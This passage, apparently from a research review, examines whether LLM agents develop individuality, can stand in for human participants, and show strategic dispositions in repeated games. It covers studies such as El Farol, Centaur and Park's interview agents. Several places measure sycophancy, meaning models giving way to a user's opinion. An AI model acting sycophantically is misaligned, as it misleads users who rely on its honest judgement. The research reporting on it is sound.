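The agents that received messages also had more varied text in their prompts, which alone could have produced more types. A stricter control would give each agent messages recorded in a different run. These control agents would read as much as the agents that exchanged messages but could not influence anyone, so any remaining difference would come from the exchange itself.

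### Telling individuality from noise

To show that agents differ, researchers need to test each one more than once. Suppose they save four agents at the end of a run and give each the same extraversion test four times, with the questions in a new order each time. The score is the percentage of extraverted answers, so anything above 50 makes an agent an E. Here are two invented sets of results that start from the same first test:

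| Agent | First test | Later tests, case 1 | Mean, case 1 | Later tests, case 2 | Mean, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 55, 39, 48 | 47 | 44, 47, 47 | 46 |
| B | 56 | 44, 58, 50 | 52 | 58, 55, 55 | 56 |
| C | 42 | 57, 45, 48 | 48 | 45, 41, 40 | 42 |
| D | 58 | 47, 62, 49 | 54 | 57, 60, 57 | 58 |

In case 1, noise alone is enough to explain the differences between the agents, even though a single test would suggest two introverts and two extraverts. The variance of a single agent's scores (the average squared distance from its own mean, with the usual correction for small samples) is about 44, so noise alone should give an average of four such scores a variance of about 44 ÷ 4 = 11. The variance of the four agents' means is 10.9.

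In case 2 the variance within an agent is 2.7, so noise alone would give the agents' means a variance of 0.7. Their actual variance is 59.7. Subtracting the noise leaves 59 for real differences between agents, which is 59 ÷ (59 + 2.7) = 96% of the variance in a single score. This is a rough estimate because there are only four agents, but the two cases are easy to tell apart.

How consistently a model behaves across conversations can depend on the behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, ran 11 models under 54 combinations of settings each, once directly after a questionnaire and once in a fresh conversation. They checked whether the combinations that scored high the first time did so again. For stereotyped word associations, the correlation was 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. For sycophancy, measured as giving way to a user's opinion,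 it was −0.02, so a sycophantic result in one conversation did not predict the result in the next.

Even case 2 would show only that the saved agents differ. To attribute the difference to interaction, researchers would have to show that agents that ran for the same time without contact differ less.

### The bar and the library

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, looked for individuality in behaviour. The problem is named after a bar in Santa Fe that people enjoy unless it is too crowded. Twenty GPT-4o agents moved around a grid with a bar in the middle, which became uncomfortable once 12 of them were inside. The agents were not prompted to go there, but most did, and in all ten runs attendance settled slightly above the limit.

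In one run, Agent 18 repeatedly left the crowded bar and announced that it was making space for others. The researchers describe this as an altruistic role that nobody had programmed. But agents in general stayed less often when the bar was crowded, with "stay" falling from 76.5% to 42.4% of moves inside it, and one of the twenty agents would leave most often even by chance. To establish that Agent 18 had a distinct role, the researchers would need to show that it left more often than chance would predict for the most frequent leaver, and preferably that it kept doing so after a restart from its saved memory.

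They also found that one agent wrote invitations on its way to the bar, talked about waiting when it was outside in a group, and expressed excitement once inside. Its messages depended more on its location than on its identity.

The most informative result came from replacing the word "bar" with "library". The agents no longer gathered in groups before going in, and the word "together" became much less prominent in their messages. Takata and colleagues attribute this to what the model had learned about the two places from its training text. Much of the social behavior that the agents seemed to develop was therefore available to each of them from the beginning. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) adds that the study used only one model size and did not systematically compare the agents with the mathematical solutions to the problem.

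### The same fifty agents, ten times

A single run cannot show whether an agent's behaviour is characteristic of that agent or an accident of the run. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) therefore ran one world ten times from an identical start, for about 700 hours in total. The world contained fifty agents with different personas, all running on the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The agents had no task, but they could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and each chose what to write to its own memory. At intervals the researchers copied every agent and tested the copies, so the tests could not affect the running world.

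In all ten worlds, the agents first contacted many others and then dropped most of them. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting if the two agents were in contact for at least seven hours in a row, where contact included reading each other's posts. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each world met this definition.

If agents have stable characters, the same pairs should form repeatedly. But some agents are more sociable than others, and two sociable agents will often pair up by chance, so the researchers used two chance models. The simpler one treats every pair as equally likely to last. The stricter one keeps each agent's number of lasting partners in each world the same but shuffles who those partners are.

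| Pairs that lasted in at least | Observed | Expected, simpler model | Expected, stricter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world | 544 | 605 | 549 |
| 2 worlds | 174 | 168 | 189 |
| 3 worlds | 56 | 30 | 53 |
| 4 worlds | 23 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 5 worlds | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Twenty-three pairs of agents lasted in four or more worlds, nearly twice as many as the stricter model predicts. Chance produces that many in fewer than one case in 400. This is good evidence that some pairs of agents suit each other, but it concerns few pairs. Of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one world, 370 lasted in only one.

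The excess over the stricter model also appeared only in this reference configuration. When Alisch and colleagues ran ten worlds with the same personas on another language model, Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more of them. An effect as large as the original would have produced about 3.7 such pairs, so this looks like a real failure to replicate. Three other collections of personas also showed no excess, but those tests had only five worlds each, too few to detect the original effect.

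The agents did not choose partners with similar characters either. The distance between two agents' questionnaire scores did not predict whether they would form a lasting pair, and similarity between their persona texts predicted it only weakly. The emotions and traits they expressed in their first two hours of contact were better predictors. Pairs whose expressed emotions were aligned and unusually strong became lasting partners at 1.24 times the usual rate, and for expressed traits the figure was 1.30. But this information added almost nothing to predictions based on how much the two had talked in those hours.

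Alisch and colleagues report that 32 of 37 measures of the whole world were stable, including the density of the network and the rate at which pairs lasted, but their criterion was loose. A measure passed if its average was at least 1.4 times its standard deviation across the ten worlds, so one that averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 7 would count as stable. Most varied much less than that, with a typical standard deviation of about 17% of the average. The criterion is also harder to meet for measures that are close to zero in every world, which was true of all five that failed.

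Totals can stay stable even if agents are interchangeable, just as a city can have the same number of marriages every year between different people. The totals also depended heavily on the model. With the same fifty personas, agents running on Qwen kept an average of 3.2 lasting partners, compared with 2.6 on Llama 4 Scout, 23 on GLM-4.5-Air and 39 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. A persona that describes someone as reserved evidently leads to different behavior on each model. The reference agents were also compared with 113 conference visitors who wore badges that recorded face-to-face contact. The agents matched several features of the visitors' contact network but differed in their lasting ties.

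### Exchanging personas and memories

Alisch and colleagues also investigated what gives an agent its identity. They added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, whose answers on a battery of personality tests fell far outside the range of the other fifty. They then made copies that combined an ordinary agent's persona with the authoritarian agent's memory, and others that combined the authoritarian agent's persona with an ordinary agent's memory.

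They scored each copy by its distance from the centre of the ordinary agents, with 1 as the farthest point that the authoritarian agent reached. Averaged over twenty ordinary agents, the results were:

| Persona | Memory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Alisch and colleagues report that exchanging either memory or persona moves an agent about 60% of the way towards its donor. The unaltered agents are 0.19 and 0.90 from the centre, and exchanging memory covers 59% of that gap, while exchanging persona covers 53%. Distance from the centre alone does not show the direction of the change, but the altered agents also lie between the two originals in a plot of the two main dimensions.

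The result counts against any simple account in which the persona is the agent's character and the memory only a record of events. It does not show that experience alone creates character, because the authoritarian agent wrote its memory with its persona in the prompt, so the memory contains authoritarian opinions as well as events. All twenty comparisons also use this one extreme agent as the memory donor, and a less unusual pair of agents might show a different balance between persona and memory.

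The effects were more vivid when the researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two ordinary agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, inside a running world and left their personas in place. With Leonard's history, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages to others in a day, compared with 53 without the swap, and addressed many of them to Leonard's old partners. Leonard's main partner, Mary, sent him 574 messages without the swap. After the swap, she sent him none and began writing to Jacquelynn instead. Mary's behaviour suggests that an agent's history can matter more to others than its persona, although this is one pair over one day.

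### Scores and behaviour

An agent that keeps its persona should act in line with it as well as describe itself that way. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then gave the models tasks such as a card game with risky choices and a set of moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model's answer. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of all its links in the human direction.

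Adding a persona changed the models' questionnaire answers much more than their behaviour. Models with an agreeable persona described themselves as far more agreeable, but they were hardly more likely to give way to the user.

Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so weak links in models are not surprising. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also asked the models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in the coming game. Within one conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at about 0.40 on average, which is within the human range. This average leaves out the word-association task, where psychologists expect a negative link. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour even within the same conversation.

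But when the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, a model can read its stated intention in its own prompt. When the researchers put them in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Giving the models 30 personas made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not restore the correlation in any of the other nine.

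So a personality test of an agent mostly measures how it describes itself. This weakens the evidence from the Myers-Briggs types on the grid and, to some extent, from the distances in the exchange experiment, but not from the change in whom Leonard's successor wrote to. More training does not obviously help. Krabbe and Shi trained two small models on text labelled with Myers-Briggs types, and the trained models displayed an assigned type no better than the original models did with a prompt. However, the ratings from the three models used as judges agreed too little to settle the matter.

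### Personas that fade

Personas can also weaken during a conversation, which researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites experiments by Li and others in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and others proposed that the model gives the opening instructions less weight as the conversation grows.

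Agents become more alike if they all drift towards the same character. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models' Big Five scores moved from those of their assigned personas towards those of the same model with no persona. The default character can also shift. Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), tracked a model's internal activity over conversations of up to 15 turns. The activity stayed close to the model's usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI.

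Persona drift is hard to measure because asking an agent about its persona may remind the agent of it. *SPASM* (2026) avoids this by questioning a separate copy with the same persona and conversation history, then comparing its answers with those given at the start of the conversation. Alisch and colleagues used copies for the same reason. Neither method shows whether an agent that can still describe its persona also acts on it.

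### The same answers from different models

Running agents on different models may not make them much more distinct. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that the answers were often very similar, whether they came from the same model or different ones. In their best-known example, they asked for a metaphor involving time and described the answers as forming two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

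Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models and 50 answers from each. They agree that the answers are concentrated, since 80.5% compared time to a river, but they dispute that there are two clusters, because the rest were scattered over many less common images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

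Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still passed the original threshold for similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Neither team collected human answers, and people asked for a metaphor about time might well choose a river often too. Simple changes to the prompt made the models' answers more varied.

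If most models mention a river when asked about time, the ten copies of Llama 2 on the grid may all mention caves and treasure when asked to explore an empty field. Two agents that mention treasure have therefore not necessarily influenced each other. But particular inventions clustered in particular groups, and agents invented more objects when their messages travelled farther, which suggests that some agents did influence each other. To measure how much they copied, researchers would have to subtract the number of agents that come up with treasure on their own.

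## The case that agents can stand in for human participants

An agent with no lasting character of its own could still be useful in research if the right prompt makes it answer as a particular person would. A human surrogate is an LLM agent that researchers use in place of a human participant to learn about people. The argument for surrogates is that a model has to pick up regularities in how different people talk, argue and choose in order to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. *Automated Social Science* (2024) describes these regularities as latent information about human behaviour that researchers can systematically explore and extract. On this view, prompting a model with a description of a person and a situation retrieves the response that such a person would give, and costs far less than recruiting volunteers.

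A surrogate might predict the average result of an experiment well but individual participants badly, so evidence of one ability is not necessarily evidence of the other.

### From homo silicus to silicon samples

The economist John Horton named the idea "homo silicus" in a 2023 working paper, after homo economicus, the self-interested decision-maker of economic theory. Horton had OpenAI's GPT-3 models play dictator games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had run with people in 2002. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) describes one of the choices, in which the dictator could take 600 units and leave 300 for the other player, or take 500 and leave 700. Horton added one-line personas, such as "You only care about fairness between players". The newer GPT-3 models chose according to their personas, but the personas made no difference in older ones.

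A model can act on a description of someone's preferences, but to predict how a real group would choose, researchers also need to know how common each kind of preference is in that group. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues took this information from American survey respondents. They gave GPT-3 thousands of short backstories based on the respondents' demographic answers, then compared the political views of this "silicon sample" with those of the respondents. The model reproduced many of the links between background and opinion in the human data.

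Aher and colleagues (2023) used experiments rather than surveys. In their "Turing experiments", a model simulates a group of participants in a classic study, and the researchers check whether the known result appears. They ran four, from behavioural economics, psycholinguistics, social psychology and research on collective intelligence. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that larger models often matched the human results more closely. But some of the most advanced models estimated general-knowledge quantities more accurately than a human crowd would.

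More capable models can also fail to reproduce human behaviour in games. Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making*, found that GPT-4, given only the rules of the ultimatum game, proposed an even split almost every time. They then added ten human decisions to the prompt, each with a reason the researchers had written. At most temperatures, the most common offer fell to 40 of 100 coins, which they interpret as a step towards the near-zero offer that economic theory predicts. The change is small, and 40% is also the average human offer in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues. A clearer problem is that the agents made only a few different offers, while the people in the comparison data made many.

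### Chatbots against 88,595 human players

On a much larger scale, *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 with 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played the same games on the teaching platform MobLab. The games were the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, a five-round prisoner's dilemma and a "bomb" game, in which a player opens boxes for money and loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. Each chatbot played every role 30 times, for no money.

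Mei and colleagues scored each role by drawing one of the chatbot's choices and one human choice at random, and counting whichever was more common among people as the more human. Averaged over the games, GPT-4 won or tied more often than a randomly drawn person, and GPT-3.5 less often. GPT-4 did worse in the prisoner's dilemma, where it mostly cooperated while most people defected, and as the sender in the trust game, where it usually sent half while people tended towards the extremes.

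This scoring rewards a player who always makes the most common choice. Suppose half of all dictators give away half the money, 30% give nothing and 20% give a quarter. A chatbot that gives half every time never loses, because it ties with the people who do the same and beats everyone else. A randomly drawn person ties 38% of the time, wins 31% and loses 31%. The chatbot therefore scores as more human than a randomly drawn person, even though a sample made of its choices would contain no selfish people. GPT-4 did give exactly half every time, both as dictator and as proposer. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who knew how such a chatbot played could always pick it out.

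One study presents GPT-4 as resembling a single plausible person, and suggests that its choices may vary about as much as one person's would over repeated games. That is not enough to show that it can stand in for a population. Neither GPT-4 nor the other chatbot tested ever gave nothing in the dictator game or contributed nothing in the public goods game, though many people did. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, about 45% of people cooperated, compared with 77% and 92% for the two chatbots. The chatbots' choices were consistent with giving equal weight to both players' payoffs. A simulated public goods group of such players would lack the free riders who help to drive down contributions in human groups.

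### Agents built from two-hour interviews

Researchers can get more variety from one model by telling it more about each person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each one about their life and views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour) and a Big Five questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To create each agent, the researchers put a participant's whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

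The second round matters because people do not always give the same answer twice. Park and colleagues therefore divided each agent's accuracy by the participant's consistency. If a participant answers 100 survey questions and repeats 80 of those answers two weeks later, an agent that matches 68 of the original answers has a normalised accuracy of 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85. The average in the 2024 study was also 0.85, with agents matching 69% of answers and participants repeating 81%.

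The widely quoted 85% is therefore the agents' normalised accuracy, and they still got nearly a third of answers wrong. Random guessing would have matched 27% of answers, a normalised accuracy of about 0.33. Agents that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, which is 0.14 lower than the agents given the interview.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, two of their answers agree with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. An agent that always gives the usual answer matches them 90% of the time, and dividing 90% by 82% gives a normalised accuracy of 1.10. An agent that scores 0.85 may therefore be more than 0.15 below the best possible score.

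In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model. The interview agents matched 69.4% of survey answers, hardly more than before, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable because the researchers removed 27 questions that resembled interview questions. More information about each person helped more than the stronger model did. In a group of 200 participants, agents that also had the person's answers to other survey questions matched about 73%. The participants themselves repeated 80% of their answers when asked again.

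Part of this success is simple retrieval, since the transcripts contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions. They also give the model some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of the interview is redundant for this purpose, since removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%.

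### Where the interviews did not help

The economic games gave a different result. The participants and their agents played the dictator game, both roles in the trust game, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. Park and colleagues converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each prediction was from what the person did. These are the results from the 2026 revision:

| Prediction | Average error |
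|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| The average human choice, for everyone | 0.28 |
| Agent with demographics only | 0.27 |
| Agent with interview | 0.28 |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

A researcher who ignored the interviews and predicted the average for everyone would have done as well as the agents. Extra information may even have lowered the correlation between agents' choices and participants', which was 0.56 for agents given only demographics and between 0.45 and 0.50 for those given interviews, survey answers or both.

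Park and colleagues trace the problem to agents that choose too much like players who maximise their own earnings. They suggest that an interview may reveal what people value but not how they act when money is at stake. The error is also hard to correct because its direction differs between studies. The chatbots that Mei and colleagues tested were too generous. The two studies used different prompts as well as different models, so this difference cannot be attributed to the model alone.

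Agents also match human behavior more easily in games with a single decision. When Bin Tareaf had groups of agents play the public goods game for ten rounds, eight of eleven models began close to the human level of contributions, but none was close to it at the end.

Three of the researchers on the interview study have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

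### Training on what people chose

Personas and interview transcripts go into the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on records of what people chose, adjusting its weights to make those choices more probable.

There are good reasons to expect fine-tuning on human choices to work where prompting fails. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the training that turns a model into an assistant can also make its simulated people unrealistically agreeable. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 trusted other players more than people do and, unlike people, became more trusting when told to be. Fine-tuning could undo some of that training and also teach the model things people leave out when they describe themselves, such as how much money they would give up for fairness.

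Fine-tuning also favours realistic variety because of how it scores predictions. A common measure of error is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to a person's actual choice. If 70% of people choose option A and the rest choose B, a model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average error of 0.61. A model that gives A 99% has an average error of 1.39, because it gives only 1% to the option that 30% of people chose. Training therefore pushes the model towards the 70% prediction, whereas an assistant has learned to give what looks like the best answer.

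Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies not in the training data, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than before fine-tuning, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

In the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' interviews and responses. Fine-tuning reduced several statistical distortions in the survey answers more than prompting Claude Opus 5.5 did. On the games, the fine-tuned model's average error was 0.24, lower than any prompted agent's, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. An agent can therefore have a low average error while barely distinguishing generous people from ungenerous ones.

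### Centaur

The most ambitious model of this kind is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents it as able to predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be written in words. The researchers assembled Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, and rewrote each experiment as text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on this dataset by adding a small set of adjustable numbers, equal to 0.15% of the model's size, and leaving the original model unchanged. Training scored the model only on predicting the words that recorded people's choices, so it learned to predict decisions and not instructions.

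Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants from the training data for testing, and also tested on experiments that differed from those in Psych-101. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) for Centaur, the original Llama and models that psychologists had designed for the particular task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
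| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options, where training had two or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

An error of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person chose, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also did well on six kinds of experiment absent from its training data, including economic games and moral decisions.

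These scores are limited as evidence that Centaur can stand in for participants, because it predicted each choice from a record of everything the same person had chosen so far. A researcher piloting a new experiment has no such record, so the model has to continue from its own choices. Binz and colleagues call this a much stronger test and ran it on three tasks. In one, the "horizon" task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8.

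### The dispute over Centaur

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that Centaur predicts people well but does not behave like them when it plays alone. They explain the difference with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after round 50. Suppose a player uses the first machine for 54 rounds and then switches for good. After the first move, a crude model that always predicts the player's previous choice would be wrong only once, but it would never switch if it played by itself.

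When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task, it predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less clearly to the swap when playing alone, and in some runs never adapted. The choices to be predicted came from a simple learning model, not from people, which weakens the evidence about human likeness. The researchers used human data for a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on that test, and it made far more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by losing track of the current one.

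The two teams disagree most directly about the horizon task, in which players choose between two machines either once or six times. People explore more when they have six choices. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues report that it did not explore more when it had six choices, and did not improve over the six rounds as people do. Centaur could match people's average score while behaving differently from round to round, which may explain part of the conflict. Settling the rest would require applying both teams' measures to the same simulated games.

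Other critics object to the claim that Centaur is a step towards a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that it would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that similar behaviour implies similar mechanisms, and calls for a closer look at the training data.

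Some results in the original paper bear on these objections. Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did, although it had not been trained on brain data. In a study of economic games, Centaur predicted human choices 64% of the time but those of an artificial player only 35% of the time. The second result does little to answer *Not Even Wrong*, because Centaur was trained on human choices, and the result does not show that it would still have failed to predict artificial players if it had been trained on such players' choices.

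When an agent stands in for human participants, reproducing their behaviour matters more than reproducing the mechanism behind it. Namazova and colleagues make this point themselves, citing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But a researcher who does not know why a model's predictions work has little basis for trusting them in an experiment unlike those where they have already proved accurate.

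### A tool for pilot studies

Anthis and colleagues argue for a more modest use of simulated participants. They list five problems, all of which they consider tractable: too little variety, inaccuracy about particular groups, sycophancy, non-human mechanisms and poor generalisation to unfamiliar settings. For now, they recommend simulation for pilot studies and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm because the real experiment will still use people. Replacing human participants altogether would require further progress on the five problems.

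Studies that predict average results support this position better than the individual-level studies do. Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, discusses a 2026 *Nature* study in which Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 people. The model was good at distinguishing more effective treatments from less effective ones. Anthis and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true effects, compared with 0.84 for forecasts by members of the public, both adjusted for measurement error. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

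Language models match some kinds of human results better than others. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), they correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 economic field experiments, but were less accurate on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication by Cui and others of 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

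Researchers also use pilot studies to estimate how large an effect will be, and the models do this badly. GPT-4's estimates in the *Nature* study were about twice the real size. If the true difference between two groups is 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A researcher who trusts a simulated effect of 0.6 would recruit about 45 per group and would probably miss the real effect. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, even agents with both interviews and survey answers overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9. Researchers can use a simulation to help choose which messages to test or to find a confusing question, but they should not use it to set the sample size.

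Anthis and colleagues also want researchers to publicly register both simulated predictions and human experts' forecasts before collecting human data. They note that the earlier version of the *Nature* study did not report how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that people found hard to predict. A surrogate would be most useful for those effects, since it adds little when it predicts a result that the researchers already expected.

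## The case that agents are players with dispositions of their own

A model that is a poor substitute for people may still have its own way of playing. Companies have begun to let agents make purchases and negotiate for customers, who need to know whether their agent will cooperate, exploit a trusting partner or keep retaliating for a past offense. Researchers who take this view use games to look for a model's strategic disposition, meaning a stable tendency in how it plays, such as how often it cooperates or forgives. A tendency counts as a disposition whether or not people share it.

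A cooperation rate on its own is weak evidence of a disposition. It may reflect the opponent, because an agent that copies its partner's moves will cooperate about as often as its partner does. It may also reflect a mistake, such as losing track of the game so far.

### One defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B play 144 different games, in each of which two players choose between two options for ten rounds. A 2023 preprint of the same title covered only three OpenAI models and no human players. The researchers also tried several smaller models but left them out of the main experiments because they chose whichever option came first in the prompt more than 95% of the time.

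They examined the prisoner's dilemma more closely. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner got nothing. One opponent was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in all the others. This earned it 90 points, compared with 72 if it had gone back to cooperating. The program ended with 10 points instead of 82.

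Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unforgiving and selfish, but their scores support only "unforgiving". Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, when defecting every time would have earned 100. It also cooperated with a copy of itself in every round, including the last. This pattern fits the grim trigger strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects. It is also compatible with the high rate of first-round cooperation that Mei and colleagues found in chatbots.

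To check whether GPT-4 had failed to understand that the program was cooperating again, the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round. It refused to forgive by default, but it resumed cooperation after a defection when one sentence in the prompt said that the other player sometimes made mistakes. The same information makes people more forgiving, at least in games with no known last round.

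### A pattern it could predict but did not follow

In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 earned fewer points than it could have because it chose its favourite option every time. It earned 10 points when both players chose that option, 7 when both chose the other player's favourite, and nothing when their choices differed. Its opponent alternated between the two options, as human pairs often learn to do, starting with GPT-4's favourite. The two players therefore matched in five rounds, and GPT-4 earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by alternating too.

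Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's next move. It predicted correctly from round five onwards, and from round three when the prompt presented the game as one between two other players. It could recognise the pattern but did not use it when choosing its own moves. When the researchers made it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round five and matched its partner in eight rounds out of ten.

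GPT-4 had to answer the original prompt with a single token, so it could not reason in writing first. Its stubbornness may have come partly from this answer format. The result is a poor guide to how reasoning models would play.

The journal version also includes an experiment in which 195 people played both games against either ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. The researchers told participants that their opponent might be a person or a program. In Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated with the predict-first version more often and earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, they reached mutual cooperation with it slightly more often, but their scores were about the same. They were also more likely to mistake the predict-first version for a person. Since no participants played each other, the experiment shows how people fare against each version of GPT-4 but not whether either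 version plays as a person would.

### "Nicer than humans"

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) seems to contradict this picture of an unforgiving player. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, and each game was repeated 100 times. The opponent cooperated at random, with a probability that was fixed within each game and ranged from 0 to 1 across games.

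Llama 2 almost always defected against hostile opponents and mostly cooperated with friendly ones, and its behavior changed most sharply when the opponent cooperated 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually and never cooperated fully. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with an opponent that always cooperated, but cooperated less than 30% of the time with any other. Fontana and colleagues found that grim trigger described Llama 3's play best. This is much like GPT-4's behavior in the other study, so the two papers' findings are more similar than their descriptions make them seem.

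The claim that these models are nicer than people is harder to support. It relies on published experiments in which people played other people, who could reward cooperation or punish defection. The models played random opponents, which do neither, so defecting earns more in every round, however often the opponent cooperates. A fair comparison would require people to play the same random opponents.

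Some of the apparent niceness also came from a weakness in handling long prompts. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within five to ten rounds. It kept defecting when its prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the whole history of the game, it gradually returned to cooperating and did so fully after round 50. Fontana and colleagues attribute this drift to a preference for positive words and difficulty in drawing conclusions from long texts. They used the ten-round window for the main experiments because it produced the defection they expected, so they based their description of Llama 2 as forgiving on the setup in which it forgave less.

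### What benchmark scores reward

Benchmarks combine many games into a score, so that researchers can rank models. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBENCH*, used ten games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four, a simplified poker, an auction, a negotiation and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They scored an agent by its relative advantage:

(own points − opponent's points) ÷ (own points + opponent's points)

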